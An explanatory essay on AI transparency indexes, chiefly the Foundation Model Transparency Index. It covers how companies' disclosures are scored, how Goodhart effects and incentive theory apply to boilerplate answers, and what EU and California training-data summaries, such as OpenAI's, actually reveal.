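# Checklist compliance and useful disclosure in AI transparency scores

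## How transparency indices turn disclosures into scores

A transparency index scores companies by how many facts on a fixed list they make public. In artificial intelligence, the main example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched in October 2023. It gives scores out of 100 to companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2023) took the format from the social sciences, where the United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries in a similar way. A company earns each point by making a disclosure that meets the stated requirement for one item on the list, called an indicator.

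A high total helps outsiders only if the points reflect information they can now find. A company might also earn points with statements too general to inform anyone. The details of the scoring determine how far this is possible and how far it has happened.

### What there is to disclose about training

Developers build a foundation model by running very large amounts of text, images or other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and changing those numbers until the model predicts the data well. Further training, called post-training, shapes how the model answers users. Someone with only the finished product sees almost none of this process.

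*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 34 "upstream" indicators, which concern how companies build their models. Twelve cover the sources of the data, which may be existing public datasets, web crawls, the developer's own users, licences from publishers and other owners, people hired to write or label examples, or other models. Three cover processing, such as removing duplicates and filtering out toxic text, and five cover properties of the resulting dataset, including its size and mix of languages. Nine cover the hardware and computation used in training, along with the energy use, carbon emissions and water use. The remaining five cover the training stages, their objectives, the code, the company's organisation chart and the cost. Outside the upstream domain, 30 indicators concern the model itself and 36 concern its distribution and use.

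Researchers want this information partly because they cannot interpret test results without it. If a test's questions also appeared in the training data, a good result may reflect memory more than ability. The share of questions that appeared in both is called train-test overlap. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) also cites earlier work in which outsiders recovered training examples, some containing personal information, from a model's outputs. Authors and publishers want to know whether a developer used their work. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks. People who study the economics of AI need compute and cost figures that are very hard to estimate from outside. Lawmakers in the European Union and California have started to require some disclosures.

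Developers have reasons to hold back. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI openly declined to describe the model's size, hardware, training compute or dataset. Google told the index team that detailed reporting on training data would help attackers corrupt it. Wan and colleagues add a less flattering reason, which is that copyright lawsuits against several developers make openness about data financially risky.

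### One indicator, from requirement to point

Indicator 21 in the 2025 edition concerns the compute of the final training run. Like the others, it consists of a question, notes on what would satisfy it, and a model answer for developers to follow. The notes contain four conditions:

- The developer must use a suitable unit, normally floating point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that the hardware performs.
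- It must describe how it measured the figure, though an estimate will do.
- The figure must cover all stages of training the final model.
- It must have a precision of one significant figure, as in 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

When developers report compute to one significant figure, 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP can stand for any true value from 0.95 × 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²⁴. This is precise enough to separate models whose compute differs by a factor of ten, and developers disclose less than they would with an exact number.

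In the *IBM Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which houses the index, IBM reports 5.66 × 10²³ FLOP for its Granite 3.0 8B model. IBM calculated this by multiplying a measured throughput of 6.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per processor-hour by 832,102 processor-hours. IBM received the point, and the scorers gave only this total as their written justification.

Writer, a company that sells models to businesses, received the same point by a different route. According to Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, it used a common rule of thumb:

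C ≈ 6 × N × T

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters active at each step and T is the number of tokens, the word fragments developers split text into. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. About two are for the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and about four are for the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. Using 50 billion active parameters and 4 trillion tokens, Writer calculated 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and rounded it to 1 × 10²⁴.

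The rule also gives a rough check on IBM's figure. Elsewhere in its report, IBM disclosed 8 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens, from which the formula gives 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, within 2 per cent of the figure IBM reported. IBM's figure is therefore believable, but it covers an earlier version than Granite 3.3, the IBM model in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). It excludes any training that separates the two versions, and the scorers did not remark on this. Developers earn the point by reporting a figure and a method, and the requirement does not include outside verification.

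Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives Google a zero for this indicator. Google wrote that it endorses the measurement method of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it helped to found, but that a FLOP figure could help competitors work out its approach. Meta named the type of chip it used to pre-train its Llama 4 models and published a total of 7.38 million processor-hours. It also received no point, as Wan and colleagues credit only IBM and Writer. Yet Meta's total would imply roughly 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at IBM's throughput, which may not match Meta's.

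Developers often seem to disclose something relevant without meeting an indicator's requirement. Islam and Zaman applied 24 of the indicators from the 2025 index to 41 releases or groups of releases, all from models whose parameters anyone can download, and found that only two met the compute requirement. Some of the others reported processor-hours or a compute budget but didn't give enough detail about the method or the stage of training the number covered. A zero therefore means that the evidence fell short of the written requirement, not necessarily that the developer published nothing on the subject.

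Two members of the index team independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator in 2025. They agreed on 89.4 per cent and settled the other 138 by discussion. The team then sent each company its provisional scores and gave it a week for a first response. Long exchanges by email and in meetings often followed. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators each, and the mean score rose by 9.71 points, almost a quarter of its final value. A small part of that rise came from the team making its standards more consistent across companies.

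The total is an unweighted sum. IBM's point for compute, which only one other company earned, counts as much as its point for publishing terms of use, which all 13 companies earned.

### Three editions

| Edition | Companies scored | Mean score | Lowest and highest | Who gathered the evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12 to 54 | The index team, from public sources | Original 100 |
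| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Up to 85 | The companies, in reports to the team | Same 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 14 to 95 | Seven companies; the index team for the other six | 100, mostly new or revised |

For the first edition, the team searched public documents using a fixed protocol, then let the companies challenge the results. All ten companies replied, and eight contested some of their scores. Meta scored highest and Amazon lowest.

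The second edition, six months later, kept the same indicators but drew its evidence from reports submitted by developers. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) states that the team contacted 19 developers and 14 submitted reports. Companies could use these reports to disclose information that had not been public, and on average they did so for 16.6 indicators. The published entries show whether each disclosure was new. For example, Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) lists the data size as 2.5 trillion tokens and notes that this was already public.

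Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that seven of the 23 companies contacted in 2025 agreed to report, and that the share agreeing fell from 74 to 30 per cent. The Stanford team compiled reports on six others itself, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, with help from an AI agent that searched the same kinds of sources. On average, the agent found information that the human searchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material, so people checked everything it found.

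The seven companies that wrote their own reports score much higher on average (54 points) than the six that did not (25). Wan and colleagues think the main reason is that a company can disclose facts in its own report that no outside search would find, though they also suspect that companies unwilling to write a report are less forthcoming in general. They tried to separate the two explanations by using six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as downloadable model weights or a change log. The gap was proportionally smaller on those six, with an average of 4.6 points for the companies that reported and 3.5 for the rest.

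The 2025 edition was also the first to change the indicators. Nine are unchanged, 36 were made by rewording, splitting or merging older ones, and 55 are new. Some requirements became stricter. To get credit for reproducible evaluations, for example, a developer must now release the code and prompts. Other requirements became easier to meet. A developer only has to name its five largest data sources of each kind, and it can often earn a point by saying that it lacks the information and naming who has it, or by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure.

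The mean score fell from 58 to 41, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the questions, the companies and the sources of evidence all changed. Part of the fall does reflect reduced disclosure, since Wan and colleagues document several cases in which a company withheld in 2025 what it had published in 2024. AI21 Labs, for example, gave its training compute as 6 × 10²³ FLOP in the earlier report and left it out of the later one.

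### What the score measures, according to its authors

Wan and colleagues define transparency as public access to information. They distinguish it from openness, which they define as public access to at least the model's weights (its trained parameters). The two are only loosely related. Writer kept its model's weights closed and scored 72 for transparency, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta released theirs and scored 26, 32 and 31.

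Wan and colleagues also acknowledge that scores partly reflect effort. Companies that wrote their own reports and discussed corrections at length with the index team scored considerably higher. They also urge caution in comparing countries, because English-language searches may miss Chinese documents, even after a Chinese speaker did an extra round of searching, and some indicators may assume American or Western ways of organising oversight. The index team's own position is another reason for caution, since the Stanford centre has partnerships with Google and IBM, and IBM holds the highest score in the index's history. The team discloses the partnerships and states that they had no influence on the scoring.

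The score measures what a company discloses, not how well it behaves. IBM earned a point on the use of customer data by stating that it does not train on such data, and a company that does train on it could earn the same point by listing its five largest sources. The team says on the index's website that it tightened the scoring rules in 2025 so that disclosures would "provide useful information", but it did not score usefulness separately.

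### Goodhart's law and two separate claims

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to become a less reliable guide to its goal once rewards depend on the measure, a change called the Goodhart effect. Before transparency was scored, a company that published many facts about its models probably did so because it was fairly open, so a count of its disclosures would have been a decent sign of openness. Once the count brings good or bad publicity, a company can also raise the count directly, most easily by writing the minimum that satisfies each requirement.

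The index's creators want it to act as an incentive. In *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the launch article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Bommasani hopes that comparison with competitors will motivate companies to improve. Wan and colleagues conclude that the index is a way to shape AI companies as well as to study them. That ambition is reasonable, but it creates the conditions under which Goodhart's law applies.

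The worry is about boilerplate disclosure, a statement so general that it would be true of almost any developer. Substantive disclosure changes what a reader can conclude or do about a particular model. Two answers to the 2025 indicator on the subject matter of training data show the contrast. Google described a "large-scale, diverse collection of data encompassing a wide range of domains and modalities" and listed web documents, code, images, audio and video. IBM estimated that 40 per cent of its documents concerned finance and business, 10 per cent news and politics, 6 per cent health, and so on. A bank choosing a model can use IBM's answer, and the scorers gave the point only to IBM. The distinction is still a matter of degree, since even Google's answer rules out a model trained on text alone.

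Whether a developer can earn points with little effort depends on the scoring rules, so anyone can check by comparing a requirement with an answer that received credit. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that in the first two editions, the team gave points on several indicators "for disclosures that were not useful", such as a developer listing "text generation" among a language model's capabilities.

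A lax scoring rule does not prove that developers have used it to raise their scores. That would require evidence that companies gave thin answers when they could have given fuller ones, and that those answers earned a meaningful share of their points. Some companies disclose more than the minimum. IBM, for example, reported its training compute to three significant figures when one significant figure would have earned the same point.

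## How a disclosure can earn a point without informing anyone

An index pays developers in points, while readers benefit from what they learn. A small model shows how the two can come apart.

Suppose an index has n indicators. Let m_j equal 1 if the developer's answer meets requirement j and 0 if it does not, and let w_j be the weight of that indicator. The score is then

S = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

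In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, n is 100 and every weight is 1, so S is simply the number of requirements met.

Each point brings the developer some reward V, such as good publicity or a customer's trust. Each answer also has a cost. This includes staff time, legal exposure and whatever rivals learn, minus any benefit the developer would get from publishing even if nobody kept score. A developer that currently falls short of requirement j gains by meeting it when

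V × w_j > the extra cost of meeting requirement j

This inequality does not include the reader's gain, which is how much the disclosure reduces the reader's uncertainty about the model or the error in the reader's best estimate. The index rewards that gain only to the extent that an answer must inform the reader to meet the requirement.

What happens next depends on how much the developer would have published without the index:

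- If it would have published more than the requirement asks, it collects the point and changes nothing. IBM's compute figure, with more digits than the rules demanded, may be a case of this.
- If it would have published less and the gap is cheap to close, it improves the answer until the answer qualifies, and then stops. More detail would cost more and earn nothing. A salesperson with a bonus for reaching a quarterly quota has the same reason to ease off after reaching it.
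- If the gap is expensive to close, it leaves the answer as it was, because a partial improvement earns nothing either.

Developers therefore tend to disclose just enough to meet each requirement. Because every point counts equally, they also start with the indicators that are easiest to satisfy and move to harder ones until another point isn't worth the effort.

Gathering at a threshold is not a fault in itself. Economist Bengt Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes a case in which an employer can infer effort perfectly from output. The employer can then get exactly the effort it wants by paying a fixed wage if output reaches the level that effort would produce, and nothing if it falls short. An index could likewise set each requirement at the level of detail readers need. Problems arise when the requirement is set below that level or covers something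 other than what readers need.

The model treats every point as equally valuable to the developer, which is probably wrong. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the 2025 edition all scored between 31 and 46, and Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid very low rankings but have little incentive to stand out at the top. If so, developers gain a lot from the first few dozen points and little from later ones, which makes indicators that are easy to satisfy even more attractive.

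The model also adds up costs one indicator at a time, whereas Google argued to the index team that the danger comes from combinations. A FLOP figure, parameter count, architecture and data summary, it said, would reveal more together than any of them would alone. The rule C ≈ 6 × N × T supports this, since anyone who knows the compute (C) and the parameter count (N) can estimate the number of training tokens (T). A company might reasonably publish two of these facts and withhold the third.

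### What a statement is worth in bits

Information theory measures what a reader learns from a statement in bits. If the reader believes the statement, and it leaves only a share p of what they previously thought possible, they gain log₂(1/p) bits. A statement that rules out half the possibilities gives them one bit. If the reader thought all the possibilities equally likely, this gain equals the fall in entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty.

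The following example is invented, including the three answers, the reader's beliefs, and the lax index that gives each answer a point.

| Answer | What the reader believed before | Share of that belief left | Bits | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "5 × 10²⁶ FLOP", to one significant figure | Compute lies between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷, evenly on a log scale | 4.4% | 4.5 | 1 |
| "More than 10 trillion tokens" | 99% sure of this already | 99% | 0.0145 | 1 |
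| "Publicly available data" | Every developer says so | 100% | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the reader's range covers two factors of ten, so it is 2 units wide on a base-10 log scale. The answer "5 × 10²⁶" stands for anything from 4.5 to 5.5 × 10²⁶, which is log₁₀(5.5/4.5), or about 0.087 units wide. That leaves 4.4 per cent of the original range, so the answer provides log₂(1/0.044), or about 4.5, bits of information. The developer earns three points for the three answers, but almost all the information comes from one of them.

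Measuring expected error gives a similar result. Before the compute answer, the reader's best guess was 10²⁶ FLOP, which would typically be wrong by a factor of about three. Afterwards, the typical error is about 5 per cent. The statement about tokens barely changes any of the reader's estimates.

The same requirement can also yield different amounts of information. In this example, an answer to one significant figure gives about 3.2 bits if its leading digit is 2 and 5.4 bits if it is 9, because the rounding interval around 2 is wider on a log scale. The amount also depends on what the reader already knows. An analyst who already knew that compute lay between 2.5 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ would get 2.8 bits from "5 × 10²⁶". Scoring an index in bits instead of points would first require choosing whose prior beliefs to use.

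The number of bits a disclosure provides also doesn't measure its importance. An exact count of the employees on a company's organisation chart could provide many bits and help almost nobody. For a reader with a definite purpose, such as estimating a model's energy use, a better measure is how much the disclosure reduces the expected error in that estimate.

### Where points and information separate

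Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, recommends that before adopting a measure, its designers imagine how people would exploit it. He calls this pre-gaming. In his example, a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so awards marks for asking questions. The students then have a reason to ask questions that waste everyone's time. The same exercise reveals several ways to exploit a transparency index.

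In the first two editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, developers could meet the capabilities requirement with "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", even if it told customers nothing new. In the 2025 edition, developers had to state which capabilities they specifically optimised for after pre-training. Only seven of the 13 companies met this requirement. Several others listed things their models do well without explaining whether they had trained for them. Tighter wording can therefore prevent uninformative disclosures from earning a point, at least for this indicator.

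When a requirement is scored yes or no, a company can disclose less detail without losing the point, as long as it still meets the requirement. In 2024, AI21 Labs said that it had trained its Jurassic-2 model on 768 Nvidia A100 chips and 2,048 of Google's TPU v4 chips. In 2025, it said that it had trained Jamba on about 1,500 processors, roughly 60 per cent from Nvidia and 40 per cent from Google. It did not say how many of the Nvidia chips were A100s and how many were the newer, faster H100s, so readers can no longer work out how much computing power was available. Wan and colleagues point out that the score did not change.

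Useful detail can earn no point if it falls short of the scoring threshold. Meta disclosed its processor-hours, which allow a rough FLOP estimate, but got no point for training compute. It did get a point for saying that it used its own computing cluster, which is far less informative to an outsider.

The 2025 index weights disclosures equally, so a developer can drop a difficult one, add an easy one and keep its total. Measuring train-test overlap, for example, means comparing a huge training set with every test the developer reports. Doing this adequately would have earned one point, the same as naming a compute provider, but no company in the index did.

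A developer can gain points for some disclosures and lose them for others without intending to, and the total may not show it. Islam and Zaman gave OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, successive open models from the Allen Institute for AI, the same score of 17 out of 24. The later release gained credit for disclosing its web crawling, the subject matter of its data and its hardware, but lost credit for its compute figure, its compute provider and the models it was derived from. A copyright holder might prefer OLMo 3's disclosures, while a forecaster might prefer OLMo 2's. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 8 against Llama 2's 6 because it gained four points, mostly for data processing, and lost two, including one for the mix of languages.

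In the same audit, all 41 entries described the stages of training and 37 gave the size of the dataset, but only three adequately broke down its subject matter and none met the requirement on overlap. The model predicts this pattern if developers disclose the easiest facts first. The pattern is not evidence that they were trying to raise their scores, since Islam and Zaman worked mainly from technical reports, which developers write for other reasons.

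**Credit for naming a category.** "Web documents" and "code" describe much of the training data of any language model. Even naming a source may reveal less than it seems to. Islam and Zaman give the example of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, where a reader can't learn from the name alone which pages the developer selected or how it changed them. Meta's report on the first Llama model named its sources and gave the proportion drawn from each, while its later reports give broader descriptions or proportions for whole categories. A requirement that accepts categories would give all of these reports the same credit.

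The 2025 rule lets a developer earn a point by naming whoever holds the missing information. The reader learns whom to ask, which has some value, but still does not have the information itself, such as energy use.

A company can earn a point by disclosing something readers already know. Nine of the 13 companies in 2025 named their compute provider, which Wan and colleagues call especially easy to disclose. All six established technology firms said that they used their own computers. Amazon and Google sell cloud computing, so their answers probably surprised few readers. The established firms were no more open than the start-ups about the rest of their compute. They averaged 18.8 per cent on the other compute indicators, while the start-ups averaged 21.4 per cent.

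Readers can also work out a fact from a developer's other answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much compute developers use, shows how to calculate training compute from a published paper without further disclosure from the developer. In one worked example, a forward pass takes 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token. Multiplying by 3 to include the backward pass, then by 25,000 tokens per batch and 300,000 training steps, gives about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

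IBM's answers in the 2025 index overlap in the same way. To one significant figure, the compute implied by its parameter and token counts matches the compute it reported. A reader who knew both counts and trusted the formula could therefore have calculated the compute to the required precision.

Holmström's lecture contains a general rule for such cases, the informativeness principle. An additional signal is worth using in a contract only if it reveals something about a person's conduct that the existing signals do not. Suppose a householder's precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglars take. The insurer should then charge a fixed excess for any burglary and cover the rest of the loss, because the size of the loss reveals nothing more about the precautions.

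Applied strictly, the principle would be slightly unfair to IBM's compute answer, giving it little credit. IBM did not calculate the figure from parameters and tokens, so its close match with that calculation gives readers a check on all of these numbers.

### Rewarding the part that can be counted

The analysis so far assumes that the developer decides about each indicator separately. In practice, the same few employees may write the index submission, the technical report and the customer documentation, so time spent on one leaves less for the others.

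Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, examined jobs that have several parts, some easier to measure than others. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while critics expect teachers to drop whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. On this view, incentive pay affects which parts of the job people focus on as well as how hard they work.

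In the simplest version of their model, a worker divides effort between an unmeasurable task, t₁, and a measurable one, t₂. How burdensome the work is depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂. The worker is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and to divide it as the employer asks. Suppose the employer gets nothing of value when t₁ is zero. Any bonus for t₂, however small, makes an hour on t₂ pay better than an hour on t₁, so the worker puts all their effort into t₂ and the employer ends up with nothing. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the worker does not mind risk.

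Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why contracts for home renovation seldom include a bonus for finishing on time. A homeowner cannot easily measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a builder in a hurry would neglect both. Commercial construction contracts often include such terms, which Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute to more standardised work and buyers who can check its quality.

A transparency index can measure whether developers meet its requirements, but not whether their documentation is clear, complete and useful on subjects it does not list. This does not imply that an index should offer no reward. That extreme conclusion rests on assumptions that fit transparency indexes poorly, since developers have customers, regulators and researchers to satisfy whatever the index does, and a submission that meets many requirements has some value on its own.

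A more general result in the same paper is easier to apply. The reward for the measured task should be weaker if work on it makes the unmeasured task harder, and stronger if work on either task makes the other easier. There are signs of both effects in AI disclosure. One company declined to take part in the 2025 index because its team was too busy to prepare a report, which suggests that such work competes with other duties. But Wan and colleagues report that companies developed internal transparency processes for the 2024 edition, and a company that has measured its energy use for an index can publish the figure elsewhere with little extra work.

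Strong rewards for the wrong thing can also produce fraud. Holmström cites the American bank Wells Fargo, where bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. Boilerplate is harder to police because a developer can meet every requirement with true sentences that tell the reader nothing new.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms by which a measure can fail under pressure, though people often use "Goodhart's law" for any such failure. A transparency index is vulnerable to all four, only one of which involves developers writing thin answers to earn points.

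*Regressional* effects come from ordinary noise and occur with any imperfect measure. If a score equals true transparency plus random error, the companies with the highest scores will tend to be those whose errors happened to raise their scores. Their true transparency is, on average, closer to the middle than their scores suggest.

*Extremal* effects appear when a measure takes values outside the range in which people learned to trust it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges, which may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. In 2023, scores on the index ranged from 12 to 54, all based on material that companies had already made public. Those disclosures are weak evidence of how informative a report is when it was written for the index and scored 95.

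*Causal* effects come from the actions of whoever runs the measure. If a teacher coaches pupils in general exam technique, their marks rise on two different tests, but marks on one test become a poorer guide to marks on the other. In 2025, the index team gave companies sample answers for the first time and discussed corrections with them. Almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the samples. When this help leads a company to publish a new fact, the score rises and readers learn something, but the score also rises when the company only rephrases a fact that was already public.

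*Adversarial* effects arise because the people being measured have goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version the cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. People chasing the reward raise the measure by changing something the designers had ignored or taken as fixed. In a transparency index, they change the wording of disclosures. Before the index existed, no company had a reason to write sentences to fit its requirements.

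Regressional and extremal effects would make high scores somewhat misleading even if every company answered as fully as it could, so a weak link between a company's score and how informative its disclosures are doesn't prove that the company wrote boilerplate.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law weak when pushing a measure further does nothing for the goal, and strong when it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur, with frequent large gaps favouring harm. The proof concerns unlimited optimisation, so it does not transfer directly to an index that stops at 100, but the distinction is still useful. Boilerplate that adds points and no information is the weak form. In the strong form, pursuing points would leave the public knowing less than before, most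 plausibly because staff abandoned more useful documents to work on the submission. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 and none for Llama 4, but its index score fell too, so it does not look as if Meta sacrificed the report to gain points.

### Vague answers as public commitments

In the model so far, a statement is worthless if readers already believed it. A defender of the index can reply that even a bland answer puts the company on record. Journalists, customers and courts can refer to it later, and the company may find it harder to do the opposite of what it said.

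The record has sometimes been useful. In 2024, Amazon said that it would tell customers when it released a new version of its Titan text models and give them time to switch. This revealed little about the technology, but customers could hold Amazon to it. In 2025, Amazon said that it did not publicly disclose versioning protocols for its newer Nova models. AI21 Labs reported a data size of 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Wan and colleagues could document both retreats because the earlier answers were on file.

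The argument requires that some possible fact would contradict the statement, that somebody has a realistic chance of discovering that fact, and that the discovery would harm the company. These conditions make the statement riskier for a company that would be lying than for one telling the truth, which is why readers can learn from it.

A reader might think that 70 per cent of developers do not train on customer data before seeing one of them claim "we do not train on customer data". If every developer would make this claim regardless of the truth, the reader should stay at 70 per cent. If all the developers who refrain would make it, but those who do train on such data would risk it only one time in ten, the reader's confidence should rise to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1), or about 96 per cent. These numbers are also invented, but they show that a short, ordinary sentence can be informative when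 a false version is risky for the developer, because an employee could expose the lie or a customer might find its own text in the model's output.

"We use publicly available data" does much worse on the first condition because there is almost nothing to check it against. A pirated book that anyone can download is literally publicly available, so even evidence that a developer trained on pirated books might not contradict the claim.

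The index can also record refusals. In 2025, Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators with the same sentence, stating that the information was proprietary. These answers earned no points and revealed nothing about the model, but they did show which 27 subjects the company had chosen not to discuss. If it later answers on any of them, the change will be visible, provided the index still includes the same question.

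## What developers wrote when the law required an answer

A company that declines to answer a question in the Foundation Model Transparency Index loses a point, but one that publishes no summary of its training data in the European Union risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU has required these summaries for new models since August 2025. California has had a similar law since January 2026, but it has no penalty of its own. Many of the largest developers have now published summaries, so anyone can compare them with what the laws require.

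### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems that Californians can use, free or paid, if the developer has released or substantially changed them since the start of 2022. Developers must post documentation on their own websites. This includes a "high-level summary" of the datasets that addresses "twelve enumerated topics", according to a March 2026 court order quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains the topics, and the table lists them beside the answers in OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*.

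| Topic in the law | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, users and human trainers, and synthetic data; OpenAI names no dataset or owner |
| What the data does for the system | Helps it "better understand human language and the world" |
| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" |
| Kinds of data | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
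| Copyright or public domain | Some data "may be protected by copyright", and some is in the public domain |
| Purchase or licence | Partners give access to some data; OpenAI does not mention buying or licensing it |
| Personal information | Some data "may" include it |
| Aggregate consumer information | Some data "may" include it |
| Cleaning and processing | "A variety of techniques", to improve performance and accuracy |
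| Period of collection | From about 2018, and still going on |
| First use | 2021 |
| Synthetic data | Yes |

Most of these answers would be true of any large developer, and only the two dates clearly distinguish OpenAI from its competitors. "Trillions of tokens" fits both Writer's 4 trillion and IBM's 12 trillion, and OpenAI uses the phrase for text, images, audio and video together. The answers containing "may" leave their questions unresolved.

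OpenAI also wrote a single page for all the systems it offers in California, so a consumer could not use it to compare two of OpenAI's own models. The bill's author, Jacqui Irwin, said that consumers could use the documentation to "compare competing systems and services", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

OpenAI's page may still satisfy the statute. It touches on every required topic, except perhaps licensing. The law lets developers give dataset size as a range and does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works. Popular AI reports that xAI's California disclosure also names broad groups of data, such as public internet data and third-party material. The state could probably challenge an inadequate summary under its Unfair Competition Law, but the statute does not define how detailed a "high-level" summary must be.

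### The European form

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, roughly what the index calls a foundation model, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the template providers must follow and guidance on completing it. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office, which issued the template, gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026.

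The template has much narrower questions than the California statute:

- For each kind of data, the provider ticks one of three size bands. For text, the bands are below 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and above 10 trillion.
- The provider names and links to every "large" public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data of its kind.
- It states whether it has licensing agreements with rightsholders and for which kinds of data, but not with whom.
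- It names its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, and describes how they behave, when they collected data and what kinds of site they visited.
- It states whether it trained on user data and which of its products that data came from.
- It names any general-purpose models on the market whose output it used as training data.

Critics who say developers have broken the rules point mainly to one further field, "Summary of the most relevant domain names crawled". Here the provider must list the "top 10 % of all domain names", in the style of "example.com", ranked by "the size of the content scraped". The list must represent the different kinds of data, and the provider can supply it as a downloadable file. Small and medium-sized companies can instead list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.

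Developers can point to looser wording elsewhere. The Commission's guidance twice says this disclosure takes a "summarised narrative form", and the Act's preamble also refers to a narrative summary. But in the guidance, a footnote to the first passage explains that the template "requires a list of the internet domain names", and a footnote to the second refers back to it. Someone who reads the whole guidance would therefore expect the disclosure to list domain names.

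It is less clear how many names a developer must list. When the template appeared, MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of the 10 per cent rule. Read literally, the rule would require a developer that crawled 5 million domains to list the 500,000 that supplied the most content. Someone might instead read it as requiring only the largest sites that together supplied 10 per cent of the content, which could be a few dozen names. Both readings require domain names, so this uncertainty doesn't explain an answer that contains none.

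Even a complete list would leave out many sites, because the field covers only pages that the provider collected or had someone collect for it. Pages that the provider took from Common Crawl belong under public datasets, where it names the archive but not the sites in it.

### OpenAI's answers for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model went on the EU market. OpenAI ticked the top size band for all four kinds of data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video.

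Readers learn little about a new model from its text band. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* compares early filings and finds Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same top band as SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters. OpenAI's comments on the data are more useful. The company wrote that it designed the training data for a model that produces text, and that it used audio and video partly through transcripts, captions and other descriptions. The million hours of video are therefore weak evidence of how much footage the model learned from.

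The template also asks for the latest date of data collection. OpenAI answered that the data includes "some data collected no later than 6 August 2026". Taken literally, this doesn't rule out later data, and it would be true of any model with some training data collected by then. OpenAI probably means that collection ended on 6 August, four weeks before release.

**Public datasets.** OpenAI said it used text from one large public dataset, Common Crawl, but gave no link and did not identify the version. Common Crawl consists of separate snapshots from different periods. A publisher who knew which snapshot OpenAI used could search it for its own pages, but from this answer it can learn only that its pages might have been available to OpenAI.

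OpenAI stated that it also used public datasets of images, audio and video, but it listed no large ones. If the list is complete, then under the 3 per cent rule no single public image dataset made up more than 3 per cent of the public image data, so OpenAI must have used at least 34 of them. The same is true of audio and video. OpenAI may have used that many small datasets, or the list may be incomplete. It wrote only that its training data "includes" text from Common Crawl, which leaves both possibilities open.

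**Licences.** The template has a yes-or-no question on whether the provider has licensing agreements with rightsholders. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked it. It explained that it enters "broad partnerships" that may include rights to show partners' content to users or access to non-public material. It also ticked all four kinds of data in the next field, which applies only if the answer is yes. A reader might reasonably conclude that OpenAI pays for access to some content, but OpenAI avoided the direct answer the template requires.

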